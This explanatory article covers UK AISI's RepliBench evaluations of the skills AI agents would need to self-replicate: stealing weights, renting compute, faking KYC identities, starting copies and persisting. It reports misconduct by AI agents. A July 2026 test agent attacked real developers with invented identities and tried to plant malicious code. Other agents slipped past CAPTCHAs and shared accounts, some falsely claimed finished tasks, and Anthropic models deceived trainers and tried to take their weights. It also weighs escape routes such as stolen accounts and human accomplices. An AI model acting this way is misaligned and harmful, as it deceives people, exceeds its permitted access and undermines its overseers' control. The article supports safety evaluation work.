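# What government AI institutes have found about the skills AI models need to replicate themselves

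## Self-replication and the government bodies that test for it

In AI safety, self-replication, also called autonomous replication, means that an AI system creates working copies of itself on other computers without human help. AI companies and governments have begun to treat it as a possible risk because a system that keeps making new copies could be hard to shut down. The harm might range from that of a stubborn spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

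The main government evidence on whether current AI systems could replicate themselves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills that self-replication requires, and it returned to the subject that December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found that models were good at renting computers but poor at getting past identity checks and at starting copies and keeping them running. The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has measured these skills less.

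### What a copy needs

Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model, which means giving the computer text and having it use the weights to calculate what text to output. Running the most capable models requires specialised chips with enough memory to hold the whole file, which an ordinary office computer doesn't have.

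A model running on the right chips only turns text into text. To act, it needs a program that carries out the commands it writes, in a browser or on a command line, then feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. UK AISI calls this program a scaffold, and a model with a scaffold and tools is an agent. A copy of an agent therefore needs both the model and the scaffold. In its most direct copying test, UK AISI asks the agent to create copies on a network of machines by "serving a set of model weights and running an agent script". It then checks whether the copy can do the same task, because the process ends after one generation if the copy cannot copy itself.

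The copy also has to keep running. Cloud companies rent out computers and close accounts with unpaid bills, so the copy needs money, a way to earn it, or access to machines whose owner hasn't noticed it is there.

To replicate itself, an agent running on its developer's servers would have to get its weights past the servers' security, find and pay for a suitable machine elsewhere, load the weights, start the agent program, and then keep the machine while avoiding the people trying to shut it down. Failure at any step would leave no lasting copy, so UK AISI tests the skills separately.

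### Worms, stolen weights and second instances

Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine without human help since long before language models existed. A worm is a small program that runs on almost any machine with the flaw it exploits. It uses the owner's electricity and network connection and needs no money. But it follows instructions that its author fixed in advance, so once administrators repair the flaw, the worm can no longer spread through it. An AI agent has to move a much larger file onto much scarcer hardware, but it can look for another way in when one closes. A worm could also send questions to a language model over the internet and act on the answers. In that case, only the worm replicates, and if the model's developer cut the connection, the worm would be left as conventional malware.

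Copying the weights once to another machine is closer to self-replication, and it may be the most alarming step for a developer, since nobody can reliably take back a file that has left the developer's systems. But the file does nothing until someone loads and runs it. If a criminal group does that, humans have supplied the help that the definition rules out. Earlier researchers had tested whether an agent could copy weights between machines or set up a basic successor, and UK AISI presented its benchmark as covering the wider range of skills that those tests left out.

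An agent can also start another instance of its own model through the developer's service. For example, a coding agent might open several more sessions to work on different parts of a program, without moving any weights. The developer's computers run every new session, and the developer can see it, charge for it and end it. One difference from self-replication is that these sessions would stop if the developer closed the account and switched off the original, while a self-replicated copy would keep running.

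The definition is harder to apply when an agent installs a different model. Suppose an agent whose model is proprietary rents a server, downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), runs it with the same agent program and passes on its own instructions. The new machine now runs an agent that no human set up, working on the same task. The new agent is better called a successor than a copy, and this doesn't count as self-replication under the definition used here, because the weights differ, and the new agent's abilities and behaviour will differ with them.

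UK AISI's phrase "a set of model weights" describes a test of skill at setting up a model on new machines. Because the phrase doesn't specify the agent's own weights, it leaves a little room to object that the program and the goal define the agent and that the weights are replaceable. But it would be odd to read a theory of identity into the description of a skill test.

This case matters in practice, whatever it is called. The agent does not have to steal protected weights, because the replacement model is free to download. The replacement is less capable, though perhaps not by much. Using outside data, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If the new model then installs itself on a third machine, that step is self-replication in the full sense. For an agent that ran on an open-weight model from the start, even the first copy would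 be full self-replication, and it would not require stealing anything.

### Capability and propensity

"Without human help" doesn't specify whether a human asked for the copy. A model's capability is what it can do when asked, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A model might be able to copy itself but never try, or it might try readily and fail.

UK AISI's two publications define self-replication differently. The RepliBench announcement defines autonomous replication as an ability, while the Trends Report describes self-replication as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which brings in propensity. Yet the scores in that part of the Trends Report come from RepliBench, where testers ask the model to complete set tasks. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out simplified parts of self-replication on request, but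 doesn't measure how often it would begin on its own initiative. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence yet of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. A reader who takes the Trends Report's definition and scores together could easily conclude, wrongly, that the institute had seen models try to do so.

Capability is still worth measuring because a model's inclinations don't matter if it can't act on them. A clear negative result is therefore more reassuring than any study of a model's habits could be. UK AISI also suspected in April 2025 that limited capability was the main thing holding models back. It pointed to experiments, including some by the AI company Anthropic, in which models under certain conditions tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control. In Anthropic's work, models whose training rewarded behaviour at odds with their values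 deceived their trainers and tried to take their own weights elsewhere. These results show that researchers can elicit such behaviour under the right conditions, but they don't establish how often it would occur in ordinary use, so they are compatible with the later report of no spontaneous attempts.

A model's propensities can still affect its results on capability tests, however. During RepliBench runs, the institute saw some models identify the environment as a simulation and then refuse to finish, while others skipped parts of a task that looked ethically dubious. Some of the recorded failures may therefore reflect refusals or skipped steps more than a lack of skill.

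### UK AISI and CAISI

The British government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, turning an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and by the time of the Trends Report the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Developers voluntarily let its staff send requests to their models, sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version. The institute has no power to approve or ban a model, and the trade association techUK (2024) explained that it did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". In *Towards technical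 best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) recorded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans in June 2025 to turn it into CAISI. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that President Trump directed federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier evaluations still carry the older name. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs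 in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The Associated Press (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, it asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST lists evaluations and voluntary standards among the centre's duties, but no authority to approve or block a release.

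An institute that relies on voluntary access to models can lose it quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report discussed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days. Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal power to delay or prohibit deployment (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). For now, when a model is not yet public,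 both institutes can test only what its developer chooses to show them.

### Why the tests run in sandboxes

UK AISI ran all the RepliBench evaluations in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated so that an agent's actions inside them have no effect outside. It used Inspect, its own open-source testing software. Where possible, it also simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers. For instance, an agent that has to open a cloud account goes through simulated email and text-message verification.

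Testing self-replication in simulation avoids the risk that a successful test on the open internet would release a self-replicating model, which UK AISI thinks could be especially difficult to reverse. Some tasks, such as deceiving a bank with a fabricated identity card, would also be illegal against a real target. Simulated tests are easier to repeat, too. UK AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at each task, and a real company might change its sign-up page or block the testers halfway through. However, UK AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and cautions that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world.

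In July 2026, in a different set of tests, the institute gave models unrestricted internet access during cybersecurity exercises. In 10 of 122 cases they went after real websites instead of the simulated targets, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. One wrote malicious software and used invented identities to try to persuade software owners to install it. Another got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and created a website. The newspaper reported no real-world harm. None of the actions it described was self-replication, but false identities and a way past CAPTCHAs would both be useful to an agent trying to copy itself. The institute admitted it should not have allowed such access without closer supervision. It tightened its controls and suspended further testing of Mythos, the Anthropic model involved.

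## How RepliBench divides replication into skills that can be tested

UK AISI decided what to test by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a system could fail. The method came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the 1960s. NASA used it more after the Challenger accident of 1986 and later published its own guide, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), which explains how to build a fault tree.

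### Working backwards from an outcome

A fault tree starts from one outcome that the analyst wants to prevent, called the top event. The analyst writes the direct causes of that event underneath it, then does the same for each cause. In the handbook's example, a power supply fed by two fuel cells and a battery fails only if all three fail, so the analyst joins these causes with an AND gate. A valve can be closed by any one of several causes, such as a hardware fault, a test or a human error, so the analyst joins those with an OR gate. Human error is then split further, because someone may have forgotten to reopen the valve after the last test or closed it by mistake during maintenance.

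The analyst has to go down one step at a time to avoid missing possible causes. If a device sends no signal, it may have received none, or it may have received one and failed to pass it on. An analyst who skips straight to the first cause will miss the second. A branch ends when it reaches something the analyst can usefully measure. A valve can have more than a hundred parts, but engineers rarely have failure data for each one, so they usually stop at the valve.

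A finished tree covers only the causes that the analyst considers realistic, so it omits any route to the top event that nobody thought of.

### Four domains and 20 task families

AISI describes RepliBench's method as a modification of fault tree analysis. The top event is an AI system copying itself across the internet, which would be a failure for the people who are supposed to control it. The branches are the things the agent would have to do to succeed. The clearest difference from a standard fault tree is at the bottom, where AISI puts evaluations instead of broken parts.

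The first split produces four domains:

- **Obtaining weights:** the agent extracts its own weights from the controlled environment that holds them.
- **Obtaining resources:** it acquires the money or the computing hardware ("compute") to run new copies. AISI sometimes calls this domain "obtaining compute".
- **Replicating onto compute:** it sets itself up on new machines.
- **Persistence:** it keeps its access to those machines and avoids coming back under human control for long periods.

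AISI says an agent would need all four, so they form an "all of these" branch. Lower branches contain alternatives. For example, the agent can look for money or compute, and it might get money by working, committing fraud or asking for it.

The type of branch affects what a failed test means. According to the tree, an agent that can't do one of the tasks on an "all of these" branch can't replicate, but an agent that fails at one of several alternatives may use another. For instance, if it can't fool a bank's identity check, it might still find a cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency.

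The logic is reversed for anyone trying to prevent replication. Blocking any one of the four domains would be enough, but cutting off the agent's money would mean closing every source of it. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the reversed diagram a success tree, and they use it to find the smallest sets of events one must prevent to rule out the top event. AISI uses the same logic to argue that a model without a required skill is probably unable to replicate.

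AISI divided the four domains into 20 task families, each of which tests one component skill. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a figure caption, so each family has an average of three or four. AISI reports testing seven models but charts the results of only the best five.

### Five example families

AISI described five of the families publicly. Two of them test skills for obtaining resources. In AWS Signup, the agent has to open an account with Amazon Web Services, a large cloud company. In Pass KYC Check, it has to fool a simple version of a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity verification that banks and some other services require. To do this, it generates a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated identity card. AISI included this family because the skill would be crucial for a rogue agent using traditional financial services.

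In the Weight Exfiltration family, the agent must move a set of model weights to another server despite security measures of various strengths, including encryption of the weights. AISI can vary the difficulty of a task by changing these measures while keeping the goal the same. A single score for a family can therefore mislead, because a model might easily copy an unprotected file but make no progress on a well-defended one.

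Recursive Replication, the copying test described earlier, belongs to the domain of replicating onto compute. It leaves out much of the replication process because AISI separately tests whether the agent can obtain weights and pay for machines.

The example from the persistence domain is Command & Control. In computer security, an attacker uses a command and control system to send instructions to machines and receive information back. An agent with copies on many machines could use a similar system to coordinate them. AISI gives the agent a fixed specification to follow, so the task measures whether it can build such a system. Outside the test, an agent would also have to realise it needed one and design it.

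Besides the outside services in its Inspect sandboxes, AISI simulated the people whom the agent tried to persuade in some money-making tasks.

### What pass@10 measures

AISI reported its main April 2025 results as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all ten fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Pass@10 is the probability that this doesn't happen:

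pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For pass@10 to be 50%, (1 − p)¹⁰ has to equal 0.5. The tenth root of 0.5 is about 0.933, so p is only about 0.067, or 6.7%. In other words, an agent that fails about 93 times in every hundred still has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Someone who needed all ten attempts to succeed would see very different numbers:

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of ten successes in ten |
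|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 6.7% | 50% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 93.3% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The best model AISI tested scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families. It also scored above 50% on the hardest variant of 9 of the 20 families.

These results show that the model was capable of most of the skills, at least in a simplified form, but not that it could use them reliably. AISI said in its announcement that the latest models "can reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". That may well be true, but pass@10 can't establish it, because a model that succeeds on half its attempts scores almost the same as one that never fails.

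Models with the same family score can also have different success rates, because a family contains several tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a family has four tasks and its score is their average pass@10. If a model has a 6.7% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, the family's score is 50%. The score is also 50% if the model always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other two, but its average success rate on a single attempt is then 50%. On these assumptions, a score of 50% is compatible with an average success rate anywhere from 6.7% to 50%.

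Evidence from coding tests suggests that real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and fewer than 1% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Much of its success came from problems it could solve fairly consistently, but it also solved a large group only sometimes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, likewise found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three attempts at a task rather than at least one.

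Pass@10 is useful in a test for dangerous skills because a single success shows that a model can do the task, and testers who tried only once could easily miss it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also points out that an occasional success can give developers a reason to train the model further, which may make the successful behaviour more common, but that a model's current pass@k (the same measure with k attempts) doesn't predict how well such training will work.

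Pass@10 is more informative about some steps of a real escape attempt than others. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the measure suits work in which a person can choose the best of several outputs. A self-replicating agent has nobody to choose for it, but it can sometimes try again. It can probably start over if it fills in a cloud company's sign-up form incorrectly, but it may not get another chance if it sets off an alarm while copying its weights. For that step, its success rate on a single attempt matters much more than pass@10.

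### Testing the parts and not the whole chain

RepliBench doesn't include a test in which an agent starts on its developer's servers and has to carry out every stage of replication in turn. This is partly for safety. An agent that could do all of this would be dangerous to run even in a sandbox, and separate tasks let AISI study the skills without asking any agent to combine them.

Testing the skills separately also shows more about where a model fails. If an agent fails at the start of a full test, the testers learn nothing about how it would have handled the later stages. Models could improve steadily at most of the skills while still scoring zero on full tests, then succeed with little warning. Separate tests let AISI see that progress and identify the skills models still struggle with, which in April 2025 included passing KYC checks and setting up lasting copies.

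The drawback of testing skills separately is that the scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would complete the whole process. For example, if a hypothetical agent has a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, its chance of passing all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%.

But if the agent could make a second attempt at any stage it failed, its chance at each stage would rise to 84%, and its chance of completing all four to about 50%. It would have to notice the failure first, though, and AISI saw some models claim to have completed a task when they hadn't taken any action at all.

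The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that when events happen in sequence, the probability of each one has to be calculated given what has already happened. They also show how large the error can be when several failures share a cause. If three backup components each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

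The stages of replication have shared causes of this kind. Skill with a command line helps a model in several of them, and a model that treats its environment as a simulation and refuses to continue may fail them all. These causes make an agent more likely to pass all the stages or fail them all, which would raise the chance of completing all four above 13%. If the agent always passed either all the stages or none, the chance would be 60%.

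Other connections between the stages would make full replication harder than the separate scores suggest. An agent starts each component test with a clear task and a working environment, but in a full attempt it would start each stage with whatever it had produced in the one before. For instance, it might rent a server with too little memory and discover the mistake only when it tried to load the weights. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem. A full replication attempt would be much longer than most coding tasks, so early mistakes would have more time to cause problems.

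AISI wrote in the Trends Report that real self-replication would require an agent to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. Scores from separate tasks can't measure the risk of detection, because a suspicious payment or unusual data transfer might not stop the agent at the time but could lead investigators to the new copy days later.

According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect RepliBench score would not show whether a model could replicate. In April 2025, the institute suggested future research on end-to-end tests in realistic security environments, but said they would be difficult to build because real-world systems are complex. It described ControlArena, a project that simulates an AI company's systems and security measures, as an important first step.

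## Obtaining compute, money and a verified identity

In spring 2025, the models' clearest strengths and clearest failure were both in RepliBench's "obtaining resources" domain. They were good at renting computers but completely failed the know-your-customer (KYC) identity check.

### Renting a machine and paying for it

AISI found that models excelled at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as using compute providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. Providers label each field on their sign-up forms and publish instructions for most of the steps, so an agent doesn't have to invent a plan. Their sites also display an error message if an entry is wrong, so the agent usually finds out about mistakes quickly.

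To choose a machine of the right size, an agent has to estimate how much memory the model's weights need. This is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the file) multiplied by the space each one takes up. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes. It would fit on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving 20 gigabytes for the text that the model is processing. An agent that rents eight of these chips will pay about four times as much as necessary. Cloud companies list the memory of each machine they offer, so the good results here aren't surprising. Still, an agent would need this skill however it got hold of a machine.

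Cryptocurrency suits software even better. One of RepliBench's simpler tasks is to create a bitcoin wallet and send a transaction. A wallet is essentially a secret number, called a private key, from which a program calculates an address for receiving payments. Anyone can generate a key without a company's permission. To spend the money, the holder signs a message with the key. Computers on the bitcoin network check the signature, but they don't check who the holder is or whether the holder is a person.

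A model that can do this can hold and spend money, but it still has to get some. AISI reported that models had "some success" at persuading simulated people to give them money, but didn't give a figure. This is fairly weak evidence that a model could earn a living, because simulated people have no savings to lose and no relatives to ask for advice. AISI has also studied persuasion in real people, and its Trends Report says that larger models shifted participants' political attitudes more. Unlike sending money to a stranger, though, changing one's mind about a policy costs nothing. An agent living on gifts would also have to keep finding new donors, because rent on a machine is a recurring expense.

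### Why the fake identity cards failed

To pass even AISI's simple KYC check, an agent had to make a convincing identity card and a convincing selfie showing the same face. Models often tried to draw the card from scratch with PIL, a programming library for editing images. PIL can place rectangles, text and a picture at chosen positions, which is enough to lay out a card, but the result looks like a diagram, and the task calls for a photograph of a physical object. AISI called these cards "overly simple". At other times models had an image generator make the whole card, or combined a generated image with edits in PIL. These attempts failed too, and AISI didn't explain exactly what was wrong with them. Image generators of the time often garbled small text and changed a person's face from one picture to the next, and either fault would be serious here.

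The published cards show that at least some models attempted the task, so refusals can't account for all the failures. They also show that the result depended partly on the tools available. A language model that knows what a card should look like will still fail if it can only draw boxes, but the same model could succeed with a better image generator. AISI expected scores on the KYC task to "substantially improve" because developers had released better image generators after the tests, so scores could rise even if models didn't get better at planning or coding.

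AISI's Trends Report found that by the third quarter of 2025, the five best models still scored higher on obtaining compute and money than in any other domain. They could have done so while still failing every KYC check, because the domain's score is an average over several task families, and a zero on one of them wouldn't necessarily pull it below the other domains' averages.

AISI doesn't appear to have published a later KYC score. The Trends Report mentions KYC checks as an example of what RepliBench tests, but gives only combined results, and AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In mid-November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer post about RepliBench. The closest was about a framework for measuring how text-based models could assist with fraud and cybercrime, which is unlikely to cover faked photographs. Image generators have improved a great deal since April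 2025, and it would be surprising if the best agents still scored zero on such a simple check, but the public can't tell whether AISI's prediction came true.

### What different identity checks prove

An agent trying to rent a computer will usually meet weaker checks before it meets KYC. They differ in what they tell the company about its new customer:

| Check | What passing it shows | What the company still doesn't know |
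|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | The customer can read messages sent to that address or number | Whether the customer is a person, and which person |
| CAPTCHA | The customer can solve a puzzle meant to be hard for software | Who the customer is, and whether software has become good at the puzzle |
| KYC check | The customer can present an identity document and a face that match | Whether the document is genuine, if the check is simple, and whether the customer is acting for someone else |

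An email address is easy to get, but a phone number is somewhat harder because a telephone company has to supply it and may itself ask for identification.

Large cloud companies generally also ask for a payment card. Even if the company never asks to see a passport, the bank that issued the card will normally have checked the holder's identity, so an agent would usually face KYC when getting the card rather than when renting the computer. Cloud companies also often limit how many of the most powerful chips a new customer can rent. Someone who wants more has to request them, and an employee may ask what they are for. For an agent that needs several such chips, this limit could be a bigger obstacle than the identity check.

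KYC checks vary widely. Some companies compare two uploaded pictures, much like the system in RepliBench. Others ask the customer to move in front of a camera, or look up the document in an official database. A model that passed AISI's simple version might still fail these stricter checks, so a pass would be weaker evidence that models could get past the strictest banks than the 2025 failure is of what models couldn't do at the time.

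### Ways around a KYC check

An agent could use cryptocurrency to rent chips without a bank, but only from companies that accept it and have suitable chips. The agent would also need a source of coins. Exchanges that convert ordinary money into cryptocurrency commonly run their own KYC checks, so an agent with pounds or dollars might still face the same obstacle. An agent that persuaded people to pay it in cryptocurrency wouldn't need an exchange. Given how well models handled transactions in 2025, getting the coins looks harder than spending them.

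An agent with a stolen account could skip the identity check, because companies usually verify customers only when they open an account. However, the real owner would get the bill, and renting powerful chips is expensive enough that the agent might have only days or weeks before the owner noticed and complained. It could use that time to move elsewhere, but it would then need another account. An agent that broke into a company's machines wouldn't need an account, though it would also have to stay unnoticed.

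An agent might also have legitimate access to somebody's money. In work separate from RepliBench, AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. It sorted them by how much they let an agent do, from reading and analysing data to making trades and transferring assets. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, with the sharpest rise in the final month. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check whether the tools worked as advertised. Even so, the trend weakens KYC as a barrier to replication, because an agent doesn't need to pass the check if a person passes it and then gives the agent control of the account.

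Finally, a human could complete the identity check on the agent's behalf. AISI allowed for this when it said in its announcement that models would face significant barriers to traditional finance "without human enablers". An accomplice with a genuine passport could open an account in an afternoon, and the agent could then use it for months. If the accomplice knew what the account was for, this wouldn't be self-replication as defined here, since a human would have helped. The case is harder to classify if the agent hires someone who believes they are doing an ordinary errand for an ordinary employer. Either way, investigators trying to stop the copies could question the helper, who could also close the account.

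None of these routes is certain to work, but an agent needs only one of them. The 2025 result is good evidence that models couldn't open a bank account on their own, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't get access to a computer.

### The incident of July 2026

RepliBench used simulated sign-up pages. In July 2026, AISI got unplanned evidence about real ones during the cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the tests compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete a challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

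AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The public can't use the models in this form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the case from three earlier incidents in which the company's models reached the internet because of a misconfigured test environment.

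AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs in which agents went after real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore went after real targets in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These fractions aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of a single connected effort.

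That agent searched the internet for anything related to its challenge and found two real software developers. By coincidence, a project name and an email domain matched details from the simulated network. The agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by compromising the developers' software, and it spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a public project. It opened accounts under invented names, using one to submit the code and another to pose as an independent user who had reviewed it and found nothing wrong.

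Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the project's maintainer about the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt himself when both accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code, but AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

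The episode is a useful comparison with RepliBench, which used simulated people. AISI had never before seen its test agents direct social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or help) at real people. The agent kept up false identities for more than a day and made a well-informed person hesitate, but it didn't get the trust in its code that it was asking for. This is a single case and didn't involve a request for money, but it suggests that success with a simulated person may not carry over to a public discussion where someone else can check the facts.

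### What the agents' accounts reveal about KYC

Several agents opened real accounts. The agent behind the attempted attack created email addresses and more than one account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agent got past bot detection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered with six providers of internet services and passed four CAPTCHAs in the process. The Hacker News reports that an agent failed a CAPTCHA at GitHub, then found another way to register.

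These sign-ups were on real websites, so they are better evidence that agents can get past email verification and checks that a user is human than sign-ups on a simulated page would be. The published reports don't include a full count of failed attempts, so they don't give a success rate. The models also had their filters switched off, so a public version might have stopped earlier.

None of the published accounts of the incident describes an agent passing a KYC check. GitHub lets people register under a pseudonym, so an invented name is enough unless someone asks for a supporting document. Opening an account as "a software user" is different from persuading a bank that a particular person exists. The incident therefore does not change the 2025 KYC result. It shows only that agents can now get through some of the checks that a company might use before KYC or instead of it.

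One Mythos 5 agent left the login details for its own GitHub account in a public place so that other agents working on the same challenge could use them, and later agents did. This illustrates a weakness in any check that happens only at sign-up, because once one agent has passed it, others can use the account without being checked.

AISI's *Incident Report* doesn't describe any agent copying model weights or starting a copy of itself elsewhere, and AISI found that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The agents were trying to complete their challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the intended limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid real people or not to use the internet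 in this way.

It isn't clear how well the agents understood that their targets were real. According to iTnews, the main agent concluded at one point in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably genuine, yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI later found Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers told it that the target was a real, unconnected person. That finding concerns what the model is inclined to do more than its ability to pass identity checks.

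### How AISI changed its tests

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, after working with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

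AISI admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It already restricted network connections in its other evaluations, and said it would add similar controls to its cyber ranges. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also planned monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test, and extra checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. It arranged an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and began looking for similar behaviour in past tests. iTnews reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts.

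AISI had not finished the security work by 1 October, when it published an update on the changes it had made and those that remained. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, an Italian news article, says that AISI has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access. This would be stricter than the August plan, which allowed access when staff could justify it. Tighter limits should protect the public from another such incident, but AISI will also have to rely more on simulated sign-up pages to find out which identity checks an agent can pass.

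## Obtaining weights, starting copies and keeping them running

After renting or breaking into a computer, an agent still needs to obtain a set of weights, set up a working agent on the new machine and keep that agent running there. In April 2025, AISI found that models struggled with the harder parts of all three tasks.

### Getting hold of the weights

A model has no special access to its own weights. The agent's commands normally run on one computer and the model on others, with only text passing between them. To steal the weights, the agent has to find where the developer keeps them, get permission to read them and send them to a machine outside the developer's network. If the developer encrypts the stored weights, the agent also needs the key. Encryption can't protect the weights everywhere, though, because the machines that run the model have to decrypt them first.

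The size of the file also helps the defender. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could move in about 19 minutes. If the developer's network allows only 10 gigabytes a day out to unfamiliar addresses, the transfer takes two weeks, which gives staff more time to notice it. Even an agent skilled at hacking would have to wait that long unless it could change the limit.

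In RepliBench's Weight Exfiltration family, AISI found that models still struggled to get past "more realistic" defences, which implies that they got past some simpler ones. It's hard to tell from AISI's announcement how close the models came, because it gives no success rate for each level of defence and names only encryption as an example. The result doesn't apply to agents that run on open-weight models.

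### Starting a copy that can copy itself

To start a copy, an agent has to move the weights to the new machine, install a program that loads them and answers requests, and connect that program to the agent script. The software has to suit the machine's chips, and one incompatible version can stop the copy from working. Engineers do this routinely, and the instructions are public. But when an installation fails, the error message is often obscure and the cause several steps earlier, so the problem is harder to fix than a missing field in a sign-up form.

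A tester could check a single deployment by sending the new model a question and seeing whether it answers. AISI's Recursive Replication family also requires the copy to be able to repeat the task. The original agent may depend on things it didn't install, such as a saved password, a software library or its own instructions. A copy without them could answer questions but be unable to copy itself. The original therefore has to work out in advance what its copy will need.

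Repeated copying matters because each generation is another chance to fail. Suppose each copy gets one try at making another working copy and succeeds with probability p. The chance of reaching the nth generation is then pⁿ, so at p = 50% only one line of copies in eight reaches the third generation. Unless p is 100%, every line eventually dies out.

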